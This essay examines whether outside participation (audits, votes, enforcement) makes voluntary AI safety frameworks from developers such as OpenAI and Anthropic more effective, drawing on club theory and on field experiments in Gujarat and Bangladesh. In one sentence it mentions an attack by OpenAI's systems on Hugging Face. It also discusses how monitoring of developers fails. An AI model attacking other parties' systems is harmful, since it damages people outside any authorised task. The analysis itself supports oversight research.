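# Does Multi-Stakeholder Governance Make Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks More Effective?

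## What voluntary AI safety frameworks are, and what outsiders can do in them

A voluntary AI safety framework is a published set of safety commitments that an AI developer adopts without being legally required to. The commitments usually name tests the developer will run on a new model and conditions it will meet before releasing the model or training it further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, dates back to September 2023, a few months after the White House gathered a first round of company pledges. In 2024, sixteen companies signed a common set of commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*.

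Under a developer-only framework, the company writes the rules, administers them and checks its own compliance. The people who would lose revenue by delaying a model therefore also decide whether it is dangerous enough to delay. Eleanor Lightbody, who heads the software firm Luminance, voiced a common complaint when she told Computer Weekly that companies with a stake in the outcome cannot mark their own homework. Many critics propose multi-stakeholder governance instead, in which parties from outside the industry, such as civil society groups, academics or independent assessors, have a defined role in writing, governing, checking or enforcing the rules. Whether this works is hard to establish, partly because effectiveness can be defined in several ways and partly because outside participation takes many forms.

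### One clause, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical.

A model reaches the threshold if, given suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

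OpenAI runs automated evaluations of what a model can do and, for each one, decides in advance what score counts as a warning. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them or ask for a "deep dive", such as a trial by outside experts. OpenAI allows for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence rather than relying on the scores alone. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since better techniques may reveal more later.

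If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On this wording, OpenAI can end the halt by writing the specification itself. Elsewhere, the document sets a stricter condition that the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do and sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject it. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

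OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and itself judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

The clause became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a coming model, Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Eleven days later, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. In November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical'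 cybersecurity rating*.

None of this appears to breach the framework, which allows release once the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to revise the text before any model got this far. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused some internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But outsiders would have to rely on OpenAI both to define "good enough" and to judge whether the safeguards meet that standard.

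Anthropic's framework depends just as much on judgement. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, is met if Anthropic observes "or expects" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared this threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model itself did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, but an outside reader could do little to verify either.

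### Where outsiders can come in

Outsiders with a role in drafting a clause like OpenAI's would help decide what "Critical" means and what must follow from it. Those who govern vote on how the scheme runs. Their vote matters most on amendments, because a company that can rewrite its rules alone can do so when they start to constrain it. Checkers examine whether the company did what it promised. Enforcers hear complaints and can act on the checkers' findings by imposing penalties, such as publicity, expulsion from the scheme or damages.

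A scheme can give outsiders one of these roles and withhold the rest. Anthropic gives them a role in checking. In October 2026 it agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But outsiders have no vote on Anthropic's policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's corporate structure. Outsiders don't enforce the policy either. Anthropic promises its staff anonymous reporting channels and protection from retaliation, and OpenAI also has a channel for employees, but the accountability sections of the two companies' documents include no way for outsiders to bring a complaint and get a ruling.

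The main arrangements in AI sort roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Role of outsiders | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Checking, at OpenAI's discretion | Test models or safeguards when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Checking | Comment publicly on some risk reports; review procedure about once a year |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Checking | Examine the company from inside, with access like an employee's |
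| White House commitments (2023) | Checking, in part | Carry out some of the testing that companies promised |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No defined role for civil society | Comment from outside on pledges that companies made at a government summit |
| White House Accord (2026) | Checking | Evaluate companies that volunteer for it |
| Frontier Model Forum | None in governance | Stay outside an association of developers |
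| Partnership on AI | Drafting and voting | Help write guidance and sit on the board beside companies |
| EU Code of Practice | Drafting | Lead the writing, as independent experts, with civil society contributing |

Consultation is not one of these roles. When OpenAI decides which risks to track, it draws "where appropriate" on feedback from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government, and its Safety Advisory Group may ask for outside opinions on the evidence it reviews. OpenAI chooses whether to ask and what to do with the answer. Consultation can still help, because an expert may spot a bad test and the company may fix it, but the expert has no recourse if the company decides not to.

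Governments at Seoul affirmed the importance of "active multi-stakeholder collaboration", yet Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that civil society had little contact with the leadership of the new public AI safety institutes and little presence on their boards. His larger complaint was that companies in a voluntary system can walk away, which leaves whoever negotiates with them little leverage. He wanted regulators to enter those negotiations with the legal power to keep a product off the market. One rough test of whether outsiders have power or are only being consulted is whether the company can go ahead despite their objections.

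A hired auditor usually fails the same test, because the company chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and decides what it covers. Anthropic, for example, commissions a third-party review about once a year of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review is designed to cover procedure, not outcomes, so from a clean result the public would learn that the risk reports came out on time and went to the right people, but not whether the risks were acceptable. Even a scrupulous auditor may be judging the company against a standard the company wrote, while hoping to be hired again the next year.

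Anthropic's other outside check, a review of the risk reports themselves, comes closer to giving outsiders a real role. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company's conduct. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes, the Trust can request a review and must approve the choice of reviewer. Otherwise, the policy requires a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets it. The timing weakens the review further, because reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. They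 then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier, but for now a hostile review could embarrass the company without delaying the decision.

### Keeping a promise and preventing harm

Compliance is how fully a company keeps the commitments in its framework. Stringency is how much the framework demands beyond what the company would do anyway. Credibility is the extent to which outsiders have good reason to believe the company's claims. A publicity campaign that persuades outsiders without giving them better reasons does not increase credibility. Effectiveness is how much the framework reduces harm compared with what would have happened without it.

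Suppose a developer already tests every model for hacking ability before release, then signs a framework that requires exactly that. It releases ten models and tests all ten. Compliance is perfect, and an auditor with full access could confirm it, so the claim is also credible. But the framework's stringency and effectiveness are both zero, because the developer would have run the same tests anyway. Now suppose a second developer, which would otherwise have allowed no outside testing, promises a month of it before each release and keeps the promise for six models out of ten. Compliance is only 60 per cent, but the framework led to outside testing of six models. If such tests prevent any harm, the second framework is more effective than the first, despite lower compliance.

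Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy raises the same issue as the thought experiment. The earlier policy committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current one separates plans that Anthropic expects to achieve regardless from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It also describes the targets in Anthropic's safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. Such rules are easier to comply with and, other things being equal, less stringent. Anthropic defends the change on grounds of effectiveness, arguing that if one careful developer pauses while careless ones press on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It is debatable whether rivals would press on, as this argument assumes, but Anthropic is right to judge effectiveness by total harm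 rather than by one company's conduct.

Vague wording also hurts credibility, because even a company that keeps its commitments has trouble proving it if nobody can say what would count as a breach. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critic found the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and could not tell what level of assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to reach.

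### What a fair test would need

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, states that industry-led codes without outside audits or sanctions rarely lead to meaningful accountability. That may well be right, but part of the support comes from work on 84 sets of ethical principles, which are looser than a framework with thresholds and tests. The failure of schemes without audits also does not show that audits would have made them work.

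To show that, a researcher needs a comparable developer-only scheme, ideally in the same industry, over the same years and with similar rules. If the scheme with outsiders also has tougher rules, the rules may explain the difference. Companies also copy each other, which can distort even a good comparison. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals take an interest in a safety practice once job candidates cite it as a reason for choosing Anthropic. If he is right, outside assessment at one company could improve conduct at its competitors, and a study comparing them would underestimate the effect.

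The researcher also needs to know which companies chose to join, and why. A developer with good security and little to hide gives up less by letting assessors in. If it later has fewer accidents than a developer that refused, the assessors may have had no effect. The bias can also run the other way. A lax scheme can attract poor performers who join to improve their reputation, which economists call adverse selection, and membership then looks harmful even if it changed nobody's behaviour. Anthropic volunteered for METR's assessment, so we would learn little about the assessment's effect by simply comparing Anthropic with a company that did not volunteer.

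It is better to count outcomes that somebody other than the company records, such as an inspector's findings or a break-in that leaves evidence with the victim, as the attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face did in July 2026. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues during a delay in training its next model, but that figure is the company's own and measures work done rather than harm avoided. Self-reported incidents are a worse measure, because a company with outside assessors may hide less, report more and look more dangerous than a rival that reports nothing.

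Even that is not enough for the harms these frameworks exist to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such events are too rare for anyone to compare their yearly rates across a handful of companies. Researchers have to settle for intermediate outcomes in AI, or turn to industries where accidents happen often enough to compare.

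## What theory predicts when outsiders join a voluntary scheme

Much of the theory about voluntary schemes comes from research on environmental programmes, in which companies promise to pollute less than the law allows. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) adapts the economics of membership clubs, such as golf clubs, to explain why a company would join such a programme and when it would keep its promise. The same reasoning applies to any promise that costs money to keep and is hard for outsiders to verify.

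### A reputation that members share

Some companies would pay to operate more cleanly if customers, investors or regulators rewarded them for it. Some of those outsiders would do so gladly, but they can't tell a clean company from one that only claims to be clean. They can't rely on the company's word, because they can't see inside the plant and the company may drop its policy next year. A scheme whose rules no single member can change gives its members a more believable label. Economists call the label a club good because non-members can't use it and one member's use doesn't reduce what is available to the others.

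The main burden of earning the label is obeying the rules. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their environmental impact. They cited start-up costs of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, including an outside audit. An audit may also uncover legal violations that a regulator then punishes, which gives a company another reason to stay away. For an AI developer, joining might delay a release. It might also make recruitment easier, if job candidates favour careful developers as Amodei suggests.

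A scheme can fail because too few companies join or because members take the label and ignore the rules, which the theory calls shirking. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) treats joining and complying as separate decisions, and a rule that helps with one can hurt the other. Demanding rules make the label more valuable but deter companies from joining. A large membership makes the label better known, but a label that every company carries doesn't set any of them apart. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash) regards this tension between attracting members and upholding standards as inherent in all clubs.

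Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against shirking: outside audits, disclosure and sanctions. They allow that some breaches may be unintentional. A small company may lack the staff or knowledge to comply, in which case training would help more than punishment. Outsiders can also fail to do their part. Shoppers who tell pollsters they would pay more for green products often leave it to others to do so, and investors may punish a company for staying out of a scheme without rewarding it for joining.

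When outsiders can't see which members are shirking, adverse selection can make a scheme's label worthless. Suppose a scheme has five careful members, which each spend 5 on obeying the rules, and five careless ones, which spend nothing (the numbers in this and later examples are illustrative, not estimates). Outsiders would give a reward worth 8 to a company they knew was careful and nothing to one they knew was careless. Since they can't tell the two apart, they give every member the average, 4. The careless members gain 4 each, but the careful ones lose 1 each and start to leave. Each departure lowers the average reward, until no careful members remain and the reward falls to zero.

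An outside check can reverse this by exposing the careless members, so that the careful ones get their 8. But the scheme may then attract mainly companies that were already careful. Potoski and Prakash expect credible schemes to draw disproportionately on companies that already did more than the law required. Such a scheme helps outsiders choose between companies, but it would prevent more harm if it attracted poor performers and made them improve.

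### When a promise is worth keeping

Let c be what it costs a company to keep a promise, p the chance that somebody detects a breach, and S what the company loses if caught. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise when

pS ≥ c

With c = 5 and S = 20, a detection chance of p = 0.1 makes the expected loss only 2, so the company breaks its promise. At p = 0.5 the expected loss is 10 and the company complies. If the scheme then adopts a stricter rule that costs 12 to follow, the expected loss is still 10, so the company breaks its promise again. To restore compliance, the scheme would have to raise p to 0.6 or S to 24. Outsiders who win a stricter rule without better checks or penalties may therefore reduce compliance.

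Outsiders can raise p by inspecting and, during drafting, by insisting on wording precise enough for an assessor to recognise a breach.

S is harder to raise in a voluntary scheme, because a member can quit to escape a fine. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, model a scheme whose only punishment is permanent expulsion. A company then stands to lose the value of all its future years of membership, after subtracting the cost of complying. If membership brings a net gain of 2 a year and the company discounts each further year by 10 per cent, expulsion costs it 20. Their condition for compliance, rearranged, is

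pV ≥ (1 − p)c

where V is that future value. The right-hand side is smaller than in the simple version because their scheme inspects at the start of each period, so a company saves the cost of complying only if it escapes detection. But V isn't fixed. A stricter rule reduces the net gain from membership unless outsiders reward members more for following it, so the rule can increase the temptation to cheat and weaken the punishment at the same time. And if the label was never worth much, expulsion is no threat.

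In this model, a scheme that has to admit every company that applies needs perfect monitoring to keep its label credible, unless customers hear about expulsions. An AI assessor who reports a breach privately to the company may help it fix the problem, but adds little to S.

Outside monitors can also help when an industry body sincerely promises strict enforcement but later regrets it. Once every member complies, inspections look like wasted money, and when a member does cheat, the body would rather negotiate than expel it. Van 't Veld and Kotchen mention delegation to an outside auditor as one way to hold the body to its promise. This works only if the auditor has no similar reason to be lenient.

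### An assessor with a client to lose

The chance of detection, p, is the chance that an assessor finds a breach multiplied by the chance that the assessor reports it once found. Suppose an assessor with excellent access finds 80 per cent of breaches but reports only a quarter of those. Then p is 0.2, and with S = 20 the expected loss is 4, too little to enforce the promise that cost 5. If the assessor reported every breach it found, the expected loss would be 16, enough to enforce even the stricter rule. Improving the assessor's access would therefore help this scheme much less than giving the assessor a stronger reason to report.

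An assessor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to stay quiet about breaches. Suppose that reporting a breach would lose the assessor a future contract worth 3, while staying quiet carries a 10 per cent risk of an exposure that would lose it 20. The expected loss from silence is 2, so the assessor does better by 1 if it stays quiet. This doesn't require bribery, because safety evidence is often ambiguous and an assessor can give the client the benefit of the doubt every time. Companies can also shop around, so lenient assessors win business from strict ones, which is another case of adverse selection.

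Concern for reputation, however, encourages honesty. If the assessor would lose 40 from exposure instead of 20, it does better by being honest, so an organisation that depends on its reputation for candour may resist pressure that a smaller or less known one would not. Still, it seems unwise to rely on this where outsiders rarely learn that an assessment was wrong.

A scheme can instead let someone else choose the assessor, pay the assessor a fixed fee from a common fund, or send a second team to repeat some of the work. In the example, if repeat checks doubled the risk of exposure to 20 per cent, silence would cost 4, more than the contract is worth. If the industry controls the common fund, the assessor still depends on the companies as a group, though not on any single one.

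### What each group brings

Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, ask who should take part in a scheme. They draw a "governance triangle" with companies, civil society groups and states at its corners, and place each scheme nearer to whichever group has the larger share in running it. The triangle has three zones for groups acting alone, three for pairs, and one in the middle for all three groups together. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would sit in the companies' corner. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, sits between companies and civil society. It has separate chambers for environmental, social and economic interests, each with members from richer and poorer countries.

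On their account, effective regulation requires four competencies: expertise, the capacity to carry out the work, independence from the regulated companies, and representativeness, meaning that decision-makers speak for the people affected. Companies know their business and can manage the work, but they aren't independent and represent narrow economic interests. Civil society groups bring moral expertise, the ability to mobilise public opinion and a good deal of independence, but they tend to lack business knowledge and money, and critics often dispute whom they represent. Rich states have most of the competencies at home, but their authority weakens across borders, where they favour their national interests.

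Abbott and Snidal conclude that no single group has everything a scheme needs, but that a mixed scheme could potentially assemble it. They also find few schemes in the middle of the triangle, several of them temporary or weak. They attribute this to the difficulty of bargaining between groups that distrust each other, and to the absence of a government or international body strong enough to bring them together.

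Their civil society corner includes every private party except the regulated companies, even trade unions, universities and ethical investors. METR would belong there, alongside groups that have never tested a model. METR could supply technical checking, while a group representing people harmed by AI could say which harms matter most to them. A board seat for "civil society" fills a gap only if its holder has the competence the scheme lacked.

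### Tougher rules and fewer members

Even a well-kept scheme may do little good if hardly anyone joins. A simple way to compare schemes is

total effect = members × share of duties kept × harm averted per duty

where every member has the same number of duties, here one each, and "harm averted" counts only harm that the company would otherwise have caused. In the illustrative cases below, outsiders make the duties more useful and the members more likely to keep them, but they also put some companies off.

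| Scheme | Members | Share of duties kept | Harm averted per duty | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-only | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Multi-stakeholder, half the companies join | 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Multi-stakeholder, three companies join | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 8.1 |

Each member averts 2.7 units of harm in the multi-stakeholder scheme and 1 in the developer-only scheme, so the multi-stakeholder scheme needs at least four members to avert more harm in total. Potoski and Prakash therefore urge researchers to measure how quickly recruitment falls as obligations get stricter.

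In the table, companies outside the multi-stakeholder scheme do nothing. If the other seven stayed in the developer-only scheme and behaved as before, they would avert another 7 units, for a total of 15.1. Companies may also copy a scheme's practices without joining. But the availability of a lax alternative may be why so few join the strict scheme. Multiplying by the number of members is also valid only if all companies are equally dangerous, which is doubtful for AI. If one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, a scheme that includes nine of ten developers could still leave most of the risk unaddressed.

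In van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, with perfect monitoring, an environmental group running a voluntary scheme sets a stricter rule than an industry association would, yet admits more companies. The association maximises profit per member, so it limits membership if the law allows. The environmental group wants the largest total benefit, so it admits companies until members have nothing further to gain. I would not transfer this result directly to AI, because the model has identical companies, a single scheme and customers who pay extra for certified goods. AI developers differ greatly, and each can use its own framework instead.

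In the model, society also does better to leave the scheme to industry when the benefits go mainly to customers, and to use the environmental group's version when they go mainly to the wider public. Most victims of a severe AI accident would probably not be the developer's customers, which favours giving outsiders control if enough companies accept it.

### The case against outsiders

Developers could reasonably object that outsiders will write bad rules because they know less about the systems. Abbott and Snidal accept that civil society groups are often short of business expertise, which is why they want companies to take part as well. Technically skilled assessors can narrow the knowledge gap further. But the company still holds most of the evidence, so even a very able outsider depends on what it agrees to show.

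Companies may also capture the scheme. They are organised, have money to spend and care strongly about the outcome, whereas consumers or farm workers in poor countries are scattered and seldom represented. Abbott and Snidal reply that opposing groups inside a scheme watch each other, and that either side can leave, denounce the scheme or start a rival. In their example from the clothing industry, some unions and campaigners left the Fair Labor Association and set up the Worker Rights Consortium, while more conservative companies left for a scheme of their own.

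A rival scheme gives campaigners an alternative, but it also lets companies choose the most lenient rules, as Abbott and Snidal warn. Campaigners' threat to leave must also be believable. It is less believable when a group relies on a company for money or for access to its models, because the company knows the group has a lot to lose by leaving.

Involving outsiders can also delay changes to the rules. The body behind ISO 14001 approves a change only if two-thirds of the members who helped to draft it and three-quarters of all voting members agree. An AI test could be obsolete before such a vote took place. For Potoski and Prakash, however, obstacles to change serve a purpose. A sponsor may earn a reputation with strict rules and then quietly weaken them, and it can make this harder for itself by giving outsiders authority over the rules. Companies need reassurance too, because a campaign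 group that runs a scheme might tighten the rules once members find it hard to leave. Supermajorities block overdue improvements as well as weaker rules, so it would make sense to require outsiders' consent for weakening a commitment while letting specialists update the tests.

The most worrying possibility is that outsiders make a weak scheme look respectable. Campaigners accuse companies of using the UN Global Compact, a set of voluntary principles with little supervision, to "bluewash" bad conduct with the UN's name. If the scheme also persuades politicians that a law is unnecessary, taking part could do more harm than staying away. Potoski and Prakash think this is plausible for some schemes, but point out that it doesn't explain why campaign groups start their own, and that a programme designed to prevent regulation may later become serious. Neither point is much reassurance for a group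 deciding whether to join an industry's scheme now.

### Predictions that evidence can test

These arguments disagree about how much outsiders help, but they imply results that researchers can look for:

- Schemes without outside checks should attract poor performers, and joining should do little to improve them. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, offers a test.
- The same assessor should report more breaches when somebody other than the company chooses and pays, an idea that researchers tried out on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.
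- Inspections should change conduct much more when a bad finding becomes public or costs the company something. If private findings work just as well, companies were probably failing through ignorance, and the theory has overrated punishment.
- Stricter rules should reduce membership, and should reduce compliance too unless checks or penalties get stronger with them.
- Schemes in which outsiders can vote on the rules should dilute them less often under commercial pressure than schemes that only consult outsiders. If the two do equally badly, the votes were not a real constraint.
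- Mixed schemes should resist capture better when the outsiders have their own money and somewhere else to go.

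## Experiments on auditing, enforcement and public trust

Experiments assign companies at random, which avoids the bias that arises when companies choose whether to join a scheme. Economists have run such experiments in factories in India and Bangladesh, checking both what the factories did and what they reported. Other researchers have used survey experiments to study what the public wants and how it reacts when companies regulate themselves.

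### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered the most polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who sent the readings to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a fresh certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report.

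Hardly anyone involved believed the audit reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up numbers.

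The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for two years at a randomly chosen half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned each plant in that half an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

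Near the end of the experiment, the colleges made the same surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, and that 73 per cent were in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings as legal, while the colleges found 56 per cent were.

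The reforms cut that 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Auditors reported more breaches once the company no longer chose and paid them, as theory predicts.

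About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good evidence that those readings were genuine.

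The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which cut their emissions but often stayed above the limit. An evaluation that counted only compliance would therefore have missed most of the benefit. The dirtiest plants may have responded most because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. In the notation used earlier, honest audits raised p, the chance of detection, for every plant, but S, the penalty, was large only for the worst offenders.

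Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the scheme separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. Paying auditors from a central pool would do little if plants could still choose a lenient one. Repeat checks would do little to deter lenient auditing if a reputation for it still won business. Reported pollution did jump when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered in its own right, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a common fund for AI assessors would be enough.

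The Gujarat experiment also took place under a legal mandate. A plant that refused to submit an audit risked closure, and in the year before the study the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about 10 per cent of the plants. In a voluntary scheme, an AI developer that disliked its assigned assessor could leave. The experiment is therefore good evidence that independent auditors can reduce harm when somebody else can punish violations, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when nobody can.

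### Checking the checkers in AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that the auditor's conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits, and I see no reason why AI would be an exception. But their remedy relied on a good supply of interchangeable auditors. Forty-two firms were auditing plants in the first year, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. With only a handful of competent AI assessors, random assignment might keep selecting the same few organisations, some of which may already depend on the developer for money or access.

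An AI assessor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, and would lose much of that knowledge if the scheme moved it to a new developer every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for auditors with high start-up costs. They also say that a small market can encourage honesty because each auditor has more reputation to lose. But they take recent American financial history as a warning that even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without official oversight.

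Measurement is the harder problem. The colleges in Gujarat could sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Two honest teams could disagree about whether an AI model can break into a well-defended network, because one may have given the model better tools or judged an ambiguous attempt more harshly. An accuracy bonus would be risky here, because assessors whose pay depends on matching a second team might all settle on the same conventional tests.

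Repeat checks would work better on narrower questions of fact. A second team could establish whether the developer ran the tests it listed, whether it ran them on the version it released, and whether the report omitted any bad results, but not whether the tests were the right ones.

Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes the conditions and sees whether the monitor reports the change. They thought repeat checks were a good enough substitute in Gujarat, where pollution varies on its own. Rahman's idea may be more useful in AI. A scheme could give assessors a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability and see who finds and reports it. The scheme could then mark assessors against a known answer, which ordinary safety testing often lacks. The test would work only if assessors couldn't tell the planted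 case from a real one, and it would reveal little about their ability to find dangers that nobody had thought to plant.

### Safety committees in Bangladesh

A later experiment concerned people whose own safety was at risk, unlike the professional auditors in Gujarat, who had no personal stake in the pollution they measured. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 garment workers, Bangladesh's government required every factory with at least 50 workers to set up a safety committee, half workers and half managers. The committee must look for hazards every quarter, recommend improvements and investigate accidents.

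The state did little to enforce the rule. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 clothing companies, undertook to enforce it on its members' suppliers instead. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) persuaded the Alliance to let her randomise which factories faced enforcement first. Her sample covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. Enforcement began immediately at 41 of the factories and after the study ended at the other 43. The Alliance helped fund the work but had no right to review or block the paper.

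Enforcement began with two days of training for four committee members. The committee then drew up an action plan, and for six months the factory had to send proof within days of completing each task. The Alliance followed up with calls, emails and visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to send proof moved closer to suspension by all 29 buyers at once. Suppliers had reason to take the threat of suspension seriously, since the Alliance suspended 179 factories during its existence.

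About five months after her first visit, Boudreau found these differences between the factories under enforcement and those still waiting:

| Outcome | Effect of enforcement |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law (index) | Up 0.22 standard deviations |
| Committees that had carried out a risk assessment | 56 per cent, against 15 per cent |
| Physical safety and awareness (index) | Up about 0.15 standard deviations |
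| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic each day | Down 15 to 16 per cent, in the 62 factories with records |
| Officially recorded injuries | Up about 25 per cent, but not statistically significant |
| Job satisfaction and well-being (index) | Down about 0.14 standard deviations |
| Wages and employment | No significant change |

All but one of the factories had a committee on paper at the start, but in a quarter of them it had met once or never. Workers' legal right to take part had meant little until buyers insisted on it. Afterwards, more workers wore protective equipment and more machines had proper guards, though factories made no faster progress on building repairs, which often needed heavy investment.

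The injury records suggest that reported incidents could be a misleading measure of AI companies' safety. Recorded injuries rose while the inspectors' checklist and the clinic logs both indicated safer factories. The increase came from minor injuries, which fits Boudreau's expectation that stronger committees would make people more willing to report injuries. None of the changes in recorded injuries was statistically significant, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

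The gains were small. On a third visit, four or five months later, compliance was still higher, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. Job satisfaction had recovered, but it had clearly improved only in well-managed factories. Those factories also accounted for most of the gains in compliance and safety, while badly managed ones did not improve. This supports Potoski and Prakash's point that threats alone won't help a company that lacks the capacity to comply.

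Boudreau also compared the Alliance's records with her own team's findings. Of the 36 factories that had gone through the programme by the second visit, 13 had committees that had never carried out a risk assessment, although the Alliance had recorded one at each. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. Although the Alliance could end a supplier's orders from 29 companies, it was wrong about a basic requirement in more than a third of cases, probably because it relied heavily on evidence that the factories sent in. An AI assessor who mainly reads documents that a developer has prepared could be misled in the same way.

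Boudreau compared committees backed by training, monitoring and a commercial threat with committees that had much less support. She did not compare them with ordinary inspectors backed by the same threat, so we can't tell how much the workers themselves contributed, or conclude that giving affected people a role makes companies safer. Her evidence suggests that the committees worked more through information than through power. Meeting minutes became longer and more practical, and workers seemed to raise more safety concerns, though that estimate was imprecise. She found little sign that workers had gained bargaining power.

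If information is what mattered in Bangladesh, the closest equivalent of a garment worker is an AI developer's employee, who can see when a team skips a test or ignores a warning. Members of the public would bear much of the harm from a serious accident, but they know nothing about a training run while it is happening. They may still have a strong claim to a vote on what risks are acceptable, based on fairness and their different interests. The Bangladeshi results don't affect that claim.

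The buyers' part might be easier to reproduce. Large business customers or government departments could refuse to buy from a developer that fails an outside assessment. Boudreau cites work by Amengual and Distelhorst, who found that a failing audit grade improved compliance among suppliers to the clothing company Gap if it came with the threat of fewer orders. The threat is weaker when customers have few alternatives. A clothing brand can usually find another factory, but a bank that depends on one of the few most capable models may overlook a bad report.

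### Voluntary action and the demand for law

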